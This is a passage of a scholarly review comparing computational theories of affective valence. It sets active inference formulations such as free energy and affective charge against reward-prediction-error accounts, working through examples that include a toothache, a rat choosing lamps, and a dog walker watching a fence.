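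Their agent has to match each card to one of four others by a hidden rule. It considers matching by shape, colour or number more likely, but the correct choice is the card that shares no feature with the one being matched. After every trial, the agent reflects on whether committing to a single rule would lower its free energy enough to pass a threshold. In one run, it committed after trial 25 and was almost certain what to do on the next trial. An agent that couldn't reflect in this way learned the rule gradually, inferring it at trial 33. In a separate run, Bayesian surprise peaked and γ jumped at the moment of insight.

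Doulfoukar and colleagues compared groups of agents with people who had reported an "Aha!" in the same task. The median insight came at about trial 55 for people and 38 for agents, and the uncertainty of their choices fell by similar amounts, 1.22 and 1.43 bits. These data describe choices, so they don't test any theory of valence.

The quantity that drives the model's update to γ is what Hesp and colleagues call affective charge, so on their confidence theory the agent would have strong evidence of a positive state at the moment of insight. On Pattisapu and colleagues' definition, the insight itself has no valence, because the agent reaches it by reflecting on old evidence and observes nothing new. On the same definition, a lucky guess that the agent gave a one in four chance would have a valence of about +4.5 under the model's preferences. Once the agent understood the rule, being right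 would have almost no valence. The confidence theory fits the pleasure of insight better, but it also implies that the agents that committed to a wrong rule would presumably feel just as good about it.

### The definitions compared

In all these models, the designer chooses the preferences or expectations used to judge whether things are going well or badly. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, tries to avoid this with a definition that needs no generative model. He measures a system's responsiveness by how strongly its actions depend on its internal parameters, a quantity that reaches zero roughly at death. Valence is the rate at which internal signals, such as hunger or pain, move the system away from that point or towards it. Under this definition, damage that produces no internal signal doesn't hurt, which fits the fact that a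 stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly.

The last column of the table shows whether the agent has a belief or prediction about its own valence, which requires more than a program that computes valence.

| Definition | What changes | Over what time | Do preferences enter? | Is action needed? | Does the agent represent its valence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joffily and Coricelli | Variational free energy | From one observation to the next | Only as expectations | No | No, but it adjusts its learning rate |
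| Van de Cruys | Prediction error, compared with the expected rate of reduction | While the error shrinks or grows | Only as expectations | No | No |
| Fernandez Velasco and Loev | The expected rate of error reduction | The near future | Only as expectations | No | Yes, as a prediction |
| Hesp and colleagues | Average expected free energy, as policy beliefs change | One update for the charge, a whole trial for the valence state | Yes | It needs policies to compare | Yes, as a hidden state |
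| Timmer | Precision of signals about bodily needs | From moment to moment | Yes, as preferred bodily states | No | No |
| Pattisapu and colleagues | Achieved minus expected log preference | One step | Yes | No | No |
| Schumann and colleagues | Current minus earlier forecasts of preference value | The last five forecasts, over the future they share | Yes | It needs a policy in progress | No |
| Hinrichs and colleagues | Error in the self-model, weighted by relevance | The present, plus carried-over feeling | Only as expectations about oneself | No, but the model assumes interaction | Yes, perhaps unconsciously |
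| Balduzzi | Responsiveness, as internal signals affect it | From moment to moment | No, distance from death replaces them | It must be able to sustain itself | No |

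## Reward-based accounts, and how expected free energy differs from reward

Pattisapu and colleagues define valence in terms of preferences and forecasts, and their definition is close to a quantity, δ, that reinforcement learning has used for decades. A reward-maximizing agent already computes δ, which is positive when things go better than the agent predicted and negative when they go worse, and learns from it. Defenders of reward-based accounts therefore ask why anyone needs more than δ.

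### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of δ, which he calls the temporal-difference error. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are the same errors when the agent only imagines the event that produces them.

Broekens's example is his six-year-old son, who plays happily on some rocks and later looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds him. The rocks are more dangerous, but the boy isn't afraid in either place because he doesn't picture himself falling. His mother is afraid at the ravine. She imagines the fall, and the imagined loss of value produces a large negative error even though she knows nothing has happened. Unlike distress, fear therefore requires a model of the world that lets the agent look ahead. Broekens thinks this explains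 why babies show distress before fear. In Joffily and Coricelli's account, by contrast, an agent can meet the condition for fear without representing the future.

The value of δ depends on which future the agent imagines. The rat about to go left has a δ of −0.79 when it imagines an empty arm and +0.21 when it imagines food. If it imagines each outcome as often as its model predicts, the errors average exactly zero, so hope and fear cancel out. To be more afraid than hopeful, the rat must either imagine the bad outcome more often than its model predicts or have values that haven't yet been updated to match its model. This seems a fair description of much anxiety, but the theory must also explain what determines which outcomes the agent imagines.

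Broekens limits his theory to valenced reactions to events. He excludes moods because they last too long, and surprise because it has no valence of its own. He also excludes pain, which he treats as a hardwired signal that contributes to reward. These limits are reasonable for a theory of emotion, but pain is surely bad for whoever feels it, so the theory covers only part of valence.

### Momentary happiness

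The best-known evidence for the reward-based view comes from a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, who asked people at intervals how happy they were during a task with monetary rewards. According to *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), happiness depended on whether people were doing better than expected, not on how much they had earned so far. The result was the same in a smartphone version with 18,420 participants.

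Rutledge and colleagues compared several formulas for happiness, according to *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, and this one described the ratings best:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ gᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ gᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ gᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current one, t. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* defines CR as the certain reward when the person chose a safe option, EV as the expected value of a gamble she chose, and RPE as the gamble's outcome minus EV. It defines the weight w₀ as her baseline mood and g as a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 that makes older trials count for less. RPE is simpler than δ because it leaves out predicted future reward.

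The formula contains both the expected value and the error, so it isn't obvious what it implies about expectations. For a single gamble with outcome O, the last two terms come to

w₂EV + w₃(O − EV) = w₃O − (w₃ − w₂)EV

If w₂ and w₃ were equal, expectations would cancel out and only the outcome would matter. High expectations make a given outcome less pleasant only if w₃ is larger than w₂. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* found that w₃ was larger in every gambling dataset it examined. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* estimated weights on valence of 0.49 for the prediction error and 0.26 for the expected value. If both are in the same units, raising the expected value by 1 raises valence by 0.26 before the outcome and, for the same outcome, lowers it by 0.23 afterwards.

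The same study estimated a forgetting factor of 0.25 for valence, so a gamble two trials back counts for 6 per cent as much as the current one. The effect of past gambles on arousal fades more slowly, with a factor of 0.49. Uncertainty about a gamble lowered valence slightly, with a weight of −0.04.

The formula fits well. In *Dissociable roles*, it explained on average 67 per cent of the variance in a person's ratings in the laboratory, 69 and 64 per cent in two online samples, and 47 per cent in a clinical sample. These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because the version used there fits six parameters to each person, including one for a steady drift in happiness over the session, and hardly anything except money varies in such a task. A good fit shows that prediction errors matter when people gamble, but not that they account for grief or boredom.

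Brain data also support reward-based accounts. Eldar and colleagues report that activity in the ventral striatum, a target of dopamine neurons, correlated with both prediction errors and later happiness ratings, and that a drug that boosts dopamine increased the happiness people got from some kinds of reward. But active inference researchers such as Krupnik, who link dopamine to policy precision, can cite the same findings in support of their view.

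In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, however, Blain and Rutledge (2020) later found that happiness followed people's errors about the probability of winning. If someone thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of winning and then wins, this error is +0.7, whether the prize is 10 points or 50. Happiness was insensitive to the reward prediction error, which also reflects the size of the prize. The task made the size of a reward unrelated to its probability, and people's choices did depend on the size.

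This brings the reward-based view closer to active inference, because what the person learns about her chances seems to be what matters. It still doesn't favour Joffily and Coricelli's formula, because an unexpected win and an unexpected loss can be equally informative, but only the win made people happier. It also shows that "valence is reward prediction error" covers several hypotheses. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* sorts many of them into three groups. The first links valence to how rewarding something is.

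### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues extend the account from happiness to mood. They propose that mood represents the momentum of reward, or whether rewards in general are getting better or worse. In their example, an animal forages among fruit trees. If it were a simple reinforcement learner, it would update its expectations one tree at a time. That is inefficient when rain has made fruit more plentiful everywhere, because each good tree is also evidence about the others. After several pleasant surprises, the animal's mood improves and makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations rise faster. The same bias helps when one change predicts another, as when the first scarcity of fruit in autumn means that winter is coming.

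*Navigating Uncertainty* gives equations from an earlier model by Eldar and Niv. Let m be mood, between −1 and 1, v the expected reward of the chosen option and r the reward received:

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

v(new) = v + α × (perceived reward − v)

m(new) = tanh(m + η × (r − v − m))

The learning rates α and η set how fast expectations and mood change, and tanh keeps mood within its range. When f is above 1, a good mood magnifies rewards. For example, if f is 1.5, an animal that expects a reward of 1 and gets 1 perceives it as 1.22, a pleasant surprise, when its mood is +0.5, and as 0.82, a disappointment, when its mood is −0.5.

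Eldar and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a bad mood makes outcomes seem worse, which worsens the mood further. The last equation, as printed in *Navigating Uncertainty*, doesn't produce this circle because it updates mood from the actual reward. A bad mood would then lower expectations, and the actual rewards would exceed them and lift the mood again. To produce the circle, that equation too must use the perceived reward.

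Eldar and Niv found evidence for this mood bias in an experiment. People played one set of slot machines, then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, then played another set with similar odds. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won later preferred the second set of machines, and those who had lost preferred the first. The striatum also responded more strongly to rewards after a win and less strongly after a loss. The groups were fairly small, with 28 people each for the choices and 13 each for the brain scans. *Misperceiving Momentum* reports that the model with a mood bias explained striatal activity better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

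The theory also implies that overly optimistic expectations can lead to depression. Suppose outcomes of 1 and 0 are equally likely, and a person learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises but only 0.1 from bad ones. Her expectation settles at about 0.67, where the upward and downward adjustments balance. The true average is 0.5, so her average prediction error is about −0.17 and her mood stays low even though nothing is getting worse. If the rates were swapped, her expectation would settle at about 0.33 and she would be pleasantly surprised on average. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this second pattern may be common, since most people are both cheerful and averse to risk.

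*How mood tunes prediction* translates the idea into active inference by replacing reward momentum with momentum in free-energy reduction. It argues that rewards correspond to sensory states the agent expects to be in. If this translation works, the happiness ratings and the slot-machine data fit both frameworks, and any real difference between the frameworks must come from their mathematics.

### When affective charge is a reward prediction error

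Hesp and colleagues note that affective charge (AC) amounts to a reward prediction error when ambiguity is negligible. Suppose each policy of the rabbit that heard a rustle leads to one certain outcome. The expected free energy, G, of a policy is then minus the log preference for that outcome, so feeding, with a G of 1, has a reward of −1, and bolting has a reward of −3. The rabbit's average expected reward was −1.238 before the rustle and −2.462 after it. No reward has arrived yet, so without discounting the prediction error δ is the change in predicted reward, −1.22, which equals the rabbit's AC.

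Negligible ambiguity isn't quite enough, however. Without ambiguity, G is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − H[Q(o | π)]

The first term is minus the expected reward. The second is the entropy of the outcomes the agent predicts, and it makes policies with varied outcomes more attractive. AC therefore matches a reward prediction error only if the policies' outcomes are about equally uncertain, or if preferences are strong enough to outweigh the difference in uncertainty.

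For AC to be nonzero, the news must also shift belief from one policy to another. If the reliable light only lowers the G of going left, AC stays at zero, even though the rat's δ is +0.19.

AC corresponds more exactly to another reinforcement learning quantity, the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the average under the agent's current way of choosing. If −G counts as value, AC is the average advantage of the policies the agent now believes it is following, measured against its prior beliefs about policies. *The pursuit of happiness* mentions a recent proposal that mood estimates the advantage function. Reward-based and active inference accounts may therefore be converging on nearly the same quantity.

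### When active inference maximizes reward

Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when an active inference agent would choose the same actions as an ideal reward maximizer. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding, that it plans a finite number of steps ahead, and that it infers hidden states exactly. They then define its preferences from the reward R:

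P(s) ∝ exp(k × R(s))

The number k (β in the paper) sets how strongly the agent prefers more rewarding states. The paper's first result is that as k grows without limit, every action sequence that minimizes G also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences are equally rewarding, the agent picks the one that keeps the widest range of future states open and gives the least ambiguous observations.

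The result follows because G contains k times the expected reward, while its other terms do not depend on k. A larger k therefore reduces the value of information relative to reward. The rat's log preference for food exceeds its log preference for an empty arm by 2.2, so if a pellet is a reward of 1, the rat's k is 2.2. A cue with an information gain of 0.50 is then worth 0.50 / 2.2, or about 0.23 pellets. With a k of 100, it would be worth 0.005 pellets. The theorem therefore describes an agent that uses information only to break ties between options with equal expected reward.

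Their second result is that the standard active inference scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans a single step ahead. For example, a rat might have to choose between two doors. Behind the first is 0.6 of a pellet. The second leads with equal probability to a red room or a green room, each with two levers. Only the left lever gives a whole pellet in the red room, and only the right lever gives one in the green room. Going through the second door and pressing a lever fixed in advance has an expected reward of 0.5, whichever lever it is, so a rat that scores fixed sequences takes the first door. But a rat that planned to look at the colour before choosing a lever would get a whole pellet every time.

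Sophisticated inference, the tree search that Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues used to simulate rumination, solves this problem by letting later actions depend on what the agent has seen by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme coincides with backward induction, a standard method for finding optimal decisions, and is optimal over any finite number of steps. They add that the published version usually infers hidden states only approximately, so its performance depends on how accurate those inferences are.

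These theorems show that a designer can turn an active inference agent into a reward maximizer by making its preferences extreme. They don't cover an agent that has to learn how the world works and where the rewards are, which is the usual problem in reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues also accept that it is unsettled whether active inference can scale to the more complex problems that reinforcement learning already handles.

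### A lamp that brings no food

The two kinds of agent differ most clearly when an observation is informative but brings no reward. Suppose the rat thinks the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Before it goes home for the day, it can look into one of two empty chambers. Each has a lamp on the left and a lamp on the right, one of which is lit. In the first chamber, the lit lamp always shows where the food is. In the second, the lit lamp is chosen at random. The rat doesn't care which lamp is lit, so it assigns each a preference of 0.5.

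In both chambers the rat predicts that either lamp is equally likely to be lit, which matches its preferences, so risk is zero. Ambiguity is zero in the first chamber, where the food's position determines which lamp is lit, and 0.69 in the second. G is therefore 0 in the first chamber and 0.69 in the second. The other form of G, which van Oostrum and colleagues prove equal to risk plus ambiguity, gives the same values, with an information gain of 0.69 in the first chamber and zero in the second.

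With a policy precision of 1, the rat chooses the informative lamp with probability 0.67. With a precision of 4, the probability is 0.94. A plain reward maximizer expects no reward from either chamber, so it has no reason to choose one over the other.

The theories of valence also differ. At a precision of 1, the rat's average G is 0.23 before it knows which chamber it is heading for. If it then learns which one from an observation, its AC is +0.23 for the informative lamp and −0.46 for the random one. Its reward prediction error is zero in both cases. Hesp and colleagues' theory therefore allows an agent to have evidence that it is in a good or bad state even when no reward is at stake.

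### Bonuses and planning

Defenders of reinforcement learning have two replies. The first is that the case is artificial, because information is usually useful later. If the rat could choose an arm after looking at a lamp, it would find food with a probability of 0.98 after the informative lamp and 0.50 after the random one. A reward maximizer that plans ahead would therefore prefer the informative lamp by 0.48 pellets, without valuing information for its own sake. Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning plans this way, treating the agent's own uncertainty as part of the situation.

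The monkeys in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's study chose to see cues about rewards that they couldn't change. At least some animals therefore seem to prefer having information even when it is useless, and planning can't explain that preference.

The other reply also covers this case, because a designer can give the agent a bonus equal to its expected information gain. In the lamp example, the informative chamber would then be worth 0.69 and the random one 0. An agent with the same initial beliefs as the rat would expect an average reward of 0.46, so δ would equal AC, at +0.23 on the way to the informative lamp and −0.46 on the way to the random one.

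Many reinforcement learning agents already have some way of exploring. Some receive a reward for curiosity, and others use Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn guess about how the world works. Da Costa and colleagues cite a comparison by Sajid and colleagues, in which an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner with Thompson sampling behaved similarly. When the experimenters removed reward, both agents still chose policies that gained information.

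An agent needs probabilistic beliefs about hidden states, and a model of how those states produce observations, to compute the bonus for expected information gain about them. A simple learner that only stores the value of each action has neither. Adding this particular bonus therefore makes a reinforcement learning agent much more like an active inference agent.

Da Costa and colleagues call such bonuses ad hoc, and say that in active inference directed exploration emerges naturally from minimizing G. An agent with a bonus may behave the same way as an active inference agent, but on this view only the active inference agent's information seeking follows from the same principle as the rest of its behavior.

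### Where the information term comes from

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that derivation. Parr and Friston had argued that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to choose policies with low expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument assumes that G is the right way to extend variational free energy, F, into the future. They compare it with what they consider a more natural extension, the free energy of the future (FEF):

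FEF = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

P̃ is a version of the generative model biased towards the outcomes the agent prefers. The two lines differ only in their first term. FEF, like F, uses what the agent would believe after the observation, while G uses what it believes beforehand. The difference between them is exactly the expected information gain:

G = FEF − information gain

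Millidge and colleagues conclude that minimizing G favors gaining information "by construction", because G is in effect the free energy of the future (FEF) minus an information term. In their analysis, an agent that minimized FEF instead would explore as little as possible.

In the lamp example, this last claim depends on how the designer builds preferences into the model. If the preferences apply to observations, as in the usual form of G, adding the information gain back to G gives an FEF of 0.69 for both chambers, so the agent is indifferent between them, like a plain reward maximizer. If the designer puts the same preferences into the likelihood instead, the informative lamp has an FEF of 1.39 and the random one 0.69, so the agent avoids information.

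Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which measures how far the future the agent predicts, both hidden states and observations, diverges from the one it desires. They note that FEEF contains the same information term as G and has a more intuitive starting point. But FEEF also equals G minus ambiguity, leaving only risk. It therefore gives the agent credit for ambiguous observations, and in the lamp example this credit exactly cancels the value of the information.

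| Quantity the agent minimizes | Informative lamp | Random lamp | Preferred lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus expected log preference (plain reward maximization) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| FEF, preferences over observations | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| FEF, preferences in the likelihood | 1.39 | 0.69 | Random |
| G | 0 | 0.69 | Informative |
| FEEF | 0 | 0 | Neither |

All of these quantities except the first can arguably be called a free energy or a divergence from a desired future, but only G favours the informative lamp. Since such small changes in the definition eliminate the preference for removing ambiguity, it is hard to maintain that this preference simply follows from minimizing free energy.

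Defenders of G have since offered a derivation from physics. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) starts from the probabilities of the paths a system can take through its possible states. For one class of systems, which it calls conservative particles, the most likely paths look as if the system were maximizing expected information gain while minimizing expected cost. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, takes the same approach and also writes expected free energy as expected value plus expected information gain.

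This is a serious answer. Millidge and colleagues found no principled origin for exploration in the discrete-time models they studied, but they had noted that one might exist in continuous time. However, the answer describes how systems of a certain kind will appear to behave, so applying it to a rat or a computer program requires showing that the rat or program is a system of that kind.

G also has more than one version. Da Costa and colleagues measure risk over hidden states, while van Oostrum and colleagues measure it over observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows that, if the agent's forecasts and targets share the same likelihood, risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on the definition it starts from. The two can therefore differ in value, although both versions favour the informative lamp.

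Even if the derivation succeeded, the designer of an active inference agent would still influence how much information is worth relative to preferred outcomes, by choosing how strong the agent's preferences are. Although one unit of information gain always offsets one unit of log preference, while the size of a bonus in reinforcement learning is adjustable, changing the preferences can have the same effect as changing a bonus. Doubling the rat's k from 2.2 to 4.4 halves the value of a cue in pellets, just as halving a bonus would.

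A designer can make a reinforcement learner value information just as an active inference agent does, so the dispute about information mostly concerns how that value is derived rather than what either kind of agent can do. Some practical differences remain, such as how well each method scales and whether the agent has to represent its uncertainty.

This means that expected free energy gives active inference less of an advantage in explaining valence than it first seems to. If AC and the prediction error of an agent with a bonus are the same number at every step, a theory that identifies valence with that number implies that both agents have the same valence, even if their designers derived the number differently. Any difference in valence would have to come from how else the agent uses the number, such as to infer its own state and adjust its confidence, as Hesp and colleagues' rat does.

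## Steady pain and expected loss: does valence track change?

Most of the definitions so far equate valence with a difference, such as that between current and previous free energy, or between received and expected value. This makes it hard to explain how a state can be bad when it isn't getting worse, or when it is no worse than the agent expected.

### Steady pain

Suppose a man has had the same toothache since Monday. By Wednesday, he predicts it perfectly well and it isn't getting worse. Joffily and Coricelli's formula, −F′, gives him a valence of zero, and they accept results of this kind. But the toothache surely still feels bad.

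The problem gets worse when valence is added up over time. Suppose the man's free energy rises from 1 to 5 when the pain starts and returns to 1 when a dentist treats it. His valence adds up to −4 at the start and +4 at the end, so the episode totals zero, whether it lasted an hour or a year. Any theory on which valence is the rate of change of a single quantity gives the same result if that quantity returns to its starting value.

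Replacing free energy with another quantity doesn't help. Balduzzi, who defines valence by changes in a system's responsiveness, writes that a system holding steady has roughly zero valence "wherever it is". Suppose an animal's responsiveness is proportional to its energy reserve, which it senses accurately. He uses a logarithmic scale, so rising from 10 to 11 per cent of a full reserve gives a total valence of +0.095, while rising from 90 to 91 per cent gives only +0.011. This explains why a meal is more pleasant for the hungry. But an animal stuck at 10 per cent and one stuck at 90 per cent both have zero valence.

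Joffily and Coricelli distinguish valence from value, which is high when free energy is low, so they could reply that the toothache has low value and neutral valence. This is consistent, but they would then have to explain why the toothache feels bad in terms of value rather than valence.

They could also appeal to the levels of the generative model. The man predicts the pain, but it still violates his more abstract expectation of being healthy. However, the formula uses a rate of change at every level, so a constant violation has neutral valence however abstract the expectation is. In their own account of anxiety, an anxious person's physical surroundings have neutral valence because they are no stranger than before, and the anxiety comes from a violation that grows faster and faster at a more abstract level. The man might likewise become more and more worried about the dentist's bill, but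 that wouldn't explain his pain.

Mood is a third possible explanation for steady pain, since moods last. But the designer sets the agent's mood, so free energy doesn't explain why it is low. A toothache is also clearly about something, unlike a mood.

The best reply is to compare progress with the expected rate, as Van de Cruys does. If the man expects his free energy to fall by 0.1 a day and it doesn't fall at all, his valence is −0.1 every day, so a longer toothache is worse in total than a short one. But people learn what rate to expect. Someone who has accepted that her back pain is permanent no longer expects progress, so her valence would be neutral. Acceptance may well make pain easier to live with, but few people would say it makes pain neutral.

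The reply would be stronger if the expectation never wore off. Krupnik suggests something like this, with any feeling agent expecting by default that its affective charge will rise. Steady pain would then always be disappointing, but steady comfort would be equally disappointing.

### When every option gets worse

Affective charge (AC) has its own version of the problem, which follows directly from its formula. Suppose some news adds the same amount c to the expected free energy, G, of every policy. The softmax function ignores a constant added to every score, so the agent's prior and posterior policy beliefs, π₀ and π, stay the same. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so c cancels:

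(π₀ − π)·(G + c) = (π₀ − π)·G + c(1 − 1) = (π₀ − π)·G

For example, a patient is choosing between two treatments with G values of 1 and 3. She learns that her disease has advanced, which raises both values by 10. This may be the worst news of her life, but her AC is zero if the news favours neither treatment.

AC should leave this out if it is only a guide to choosing, because news that makes every option equally worse gives her no reason to change her choice or to trust her comparison of the treatments any less. The omission is an objection only if AC is supposed to be valence.

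Hesp and colleagues treat AC only as evidence about a valence state, which can persist from one trial to the next. But persistence only delays the problem, because an AC of zero is no evidence either way. Bauermeister and Lanillos give probabilities of changing state for this model. With those probabilities, a rat that is certain its state is negative, and whose AC is zero from then on, starts the next three trials with probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53 that its state is positive. By the third trial, it believes its state is probably positive, even if all its options are as bad as ever.

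The reply works much better if bodily signals also count as evidence about the valence state. Suppose a pain signal is four times as likely in a negative state as in a positive one, and the rat receives it on every trial. The probability of a positive state then settles at about 0.12 by the end of each trial and stays there while the pain lasts. This is a natural extension of the model, but the simulated rat received no such signal.

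According to *Metacognitive Feelings*, theories based on the body describe a mechanism for regulating the body, while theories based on prediction errors provide the computational equivalent of valence. In the extended model, however, the body also provides evidence about valence, and when pain is steady, all of the evidence comes from the body. That evidence depends on how strong or persistent a signal is, not on any change.

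### Expected losses and welcome surprises

*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) argues that valence is identical to "goal-relative prediction error", the signal that indicates whether a learning system is getting closer to its goals. Berg distinguishes this from surprise. An agent that hoped for a modest reward and receives a windfall is very surprised and feels good, while one that expects a large penalty and receives it is hardly surprised and feels bad.

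Both judgements seem right, but the second doesn't fit the formula he gives for reinforcement learning, which is the ordinary reward prediction error, δ. If an agent fully expects a penalty of 10 and nothing afterwards, its value estimate beforehand is −10. When the penalty arrives, δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0.

Berg could instead compare the outcome with the agent's goal and ignore its expectations. If the goal was to lose nothing, the penalty would have a valence of −10, as he wants. But an agent that wanted a reward of 1 and received it would have a valence of zero, so getting what it wanted would feel neither good nor bad.

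Other definitions have trouble with the same cases. The table shows the result of applying each formula directly, without using several levels of a model or a separate valence state.

| Definition | Steady pain, once predicted | News that makes every option equally worse | Expected loss, when it arrives | Welcome surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joffily and Coricelli | Zero | Negative if the news is surprising | Zero or positive | Negative |
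| Affective charge | Zero | Zero | Zero | Positive only if it favours better policies |
| Pattisapu and colleagues | Zero | Zero, unless the agent dislikes the news itself | Zero | Positive |
| Schumann and colleagues | Zero | Negative | Zero | Positive |
| Reward prediction error | Zero | Negative | Zero | Positive |
| Balduzzi | Zero | Negative if an internal forecast registers it | Near zero if a cue came first | Positive if an internal signal registers it |

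Four of the six assign positive valence to a welcome surprise, at least when the agent registers it. None of them assigns negative valence to an expected loss when it arrives.

Defenders can reply that the loss was bad earlier, when the agent found out about it. If a court announces a fine of 10, δ is −10 at the announcement and zero on the day of payment. Similarly, as Balduzzi's simulated body learns to predict a drain on its energy, negative valence moves from the drain to the cue that predicts it, and valence is positive if the drain then doesn't come. This explains dread and relief well, and it fits a fine fairly well, since paying may be a formality by then. But it doesn't explain why a dentist's drill still hurts after a week of dread.

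*Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point against Joffily and Coricelli with the example of an injection at the doctor's. The patient knows that she will get the injection and that it will hurt. Joffily and Coricelli hold that meeting an expectation always produces positive emotion, so to explain why it feels bad they need some other expectation that the injection violates. Ransom and colleagues agree that this explanation works for the pedestrian in the path of a bicycle, who didn't expect to be injured on her walk, but people do expect injections at the doctor's. One could suppose that everyone has a standing expectation of never being injured, but Ransom and colleagues call this somewhat ad hoc.

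The placebo evidence Berg cites also counts against equating valence with δ. Bingel and colleagues kept a painful heat stimulus and the dose of a painkiller fixed. The drug gave twice as much relief when people expected it to work, and none when their expectations were negative. If the badness of pain were its difference from what people expected, negative expectations should have made it feel less bad.

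Perhaps expectations change the pain itself, and the brain calculates the prediction error afterwards. Suppose a stimulus would normally hurt at 6 on a scale of 10, and people feel something halfway between that and what they expect. Someone who expects 8 would feel 7, and someone who expects 4 would feel 5. The first person would then have positive valence because the pain is milder than she expected, and the second would have negative valence because it is worse, even though the first is in more pain.

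*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes a simpler relationship between valence and error. On this account, the error signal is the difference between expected and actual valence. Someone eating an apple compares the pleasure she expected with the pleasure she gets, and uses the difference to revise the value she attaches to apples. If she expects a pleasure of 5 and gets 5, the error is zero and the apple is still delicious. Likewise, an expected loss can feel exactly as bad as she predicted.

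The formula that Rutledge and colleagues fitted to happiness ratings handles expected losses better than δ does, because it gives expected value its own positive weight. A gamble that someone will almost certainly lose therefore lowers predicted happiness even when the prediction error is tiny.

Ransom and colleagues add that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Joffily and Coricelli's theory doesn't predict this, because in it a rise of 1 in free energy is exactly as bad as a fall of 1 is good. Joffily and Coricelli could answer that losing $10 may raise free energy by more than gaining $10 lowers it, but they would have to explain why. Balduzzi's logarithm gives an explanation. If an animal's responsiveness is 0.5, the total valence is −0.22 for losing 0.1 and +0.18 for gaining 0.1.

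### The dog that is seldom there

Ransom and colleagues' main argument is about attention. In predictive processing, an agent attends to the sensory signals it expects to be most precise, meaning most reliable. (This precision is different from policy precision, γ.) But people also attend to things they associate with reward or punishment. Psychologists call this affect-biased attention.

In their example, someone walks her dog past the same house every day. Once, a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking. From then on she watches the fence as she passes, even though the Doberman is seldom in the yard. Looking at the fence is unlikely to reveal a dog, so Ransom and colleagues argue that she has no reason to expect a precise signal of one. Similarly, if pressing a button when a light comes on pays out 1 per cent of the time, the light is a poor predictor of reward, but people would still watch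 it closely if the prize were $1,000.

In Joffily and Coricelli's theory, negative valence makes an agent give more weight to new prediction errors, so the walker would pay more attention if she were anxious. But on their theory she is anxious only if free energy is rising at some level of her model, and Ransom and colleagues can't find one where it is. She doesn't expect the dog to be there. Her heart may beat faster as she reaches the fence, but by now she predicts that too. The theory also seems to imply that positive valence reduces attention, which is the wrong result for the $1,000 prize.

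Many experiments have found that emotionally significant things attract attention even when they are neither conspicuous nor relevant to the task. Features once associated with reward can keep attracting attention after the reward stops. Ransom and colleagues acknowledge that this research hasn't directly addressed how precise people expected the signals to be. Their argument therefore depends on examples like the Doberman, and reward may affect attention partly by changing precision. They cite an experiment by van Steenbergen and colleagues in which larger rewards made the brain's representations of relevant images more precise.

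Ransom and colleagues object to theories that equate how desirable an outcome is with how probable the agent thinks it is. A better reply within active inference is to give the agent separate preferences, as van Oostrum and colleagues do. Such an agent can think an outcome very unlikely and still dislike it intensely.

Suppose the walker thinks the probability that the dog is there is 0.02. Being startled is 40 units of log preference worse than a quiet walk. Watching the fence prevents this but is itself 0.3 units worse than not watching. Watching therefore improves her expected log preference by 0.02 × 40 − 0.3 = 0.5. It also tells her whether the dog is there, but this information lowers G by only another 0.1 because she was already nearly sure. The G of watching is therefore 0.6 lower than the G of walking on, and with a γ of 1 she watches with a probability of 0.65.

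This reply answers the objection by conceding most of it. Ransom and colleagues think the theory of attention needs costs and benefits in addition to precision, and the walker's preferences are costs and benefits. The reply doesn't explain how she feels, because the calculation would be the same for an agent without valence. It also doesn't obviously explain why people still notice things that have stopped being rewarding, although the habit term in the policy rule might.

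### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something (being motivated to get it) from liking it (enjoying it). Berg describes influential work by Berridge and Robinson, who found that an animal depleted of dopamine stops pursuing rewards but still shows largely normal signs of pleasure when it consumes them. Liking seems to depend more on the brain's opioids.

This is awkward for any theory that treats dopamine as the brain's signal of valence. If bursts of dopamine signal affective charge, as Krupnik suggests, an animal without dopamine has little or no affective charge but still enjoys sugar. The same argument applies if the bursts signal δ instead. Both quantities would then better explain why animals pursue things than why they enjoy them.

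Berg answers that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. He leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal or only a more primitive judgement of whether a sensation is good or bad. This matters for his thesis because, if liking involves no comparison, one kind of valence isn't goal-relative prediction error.

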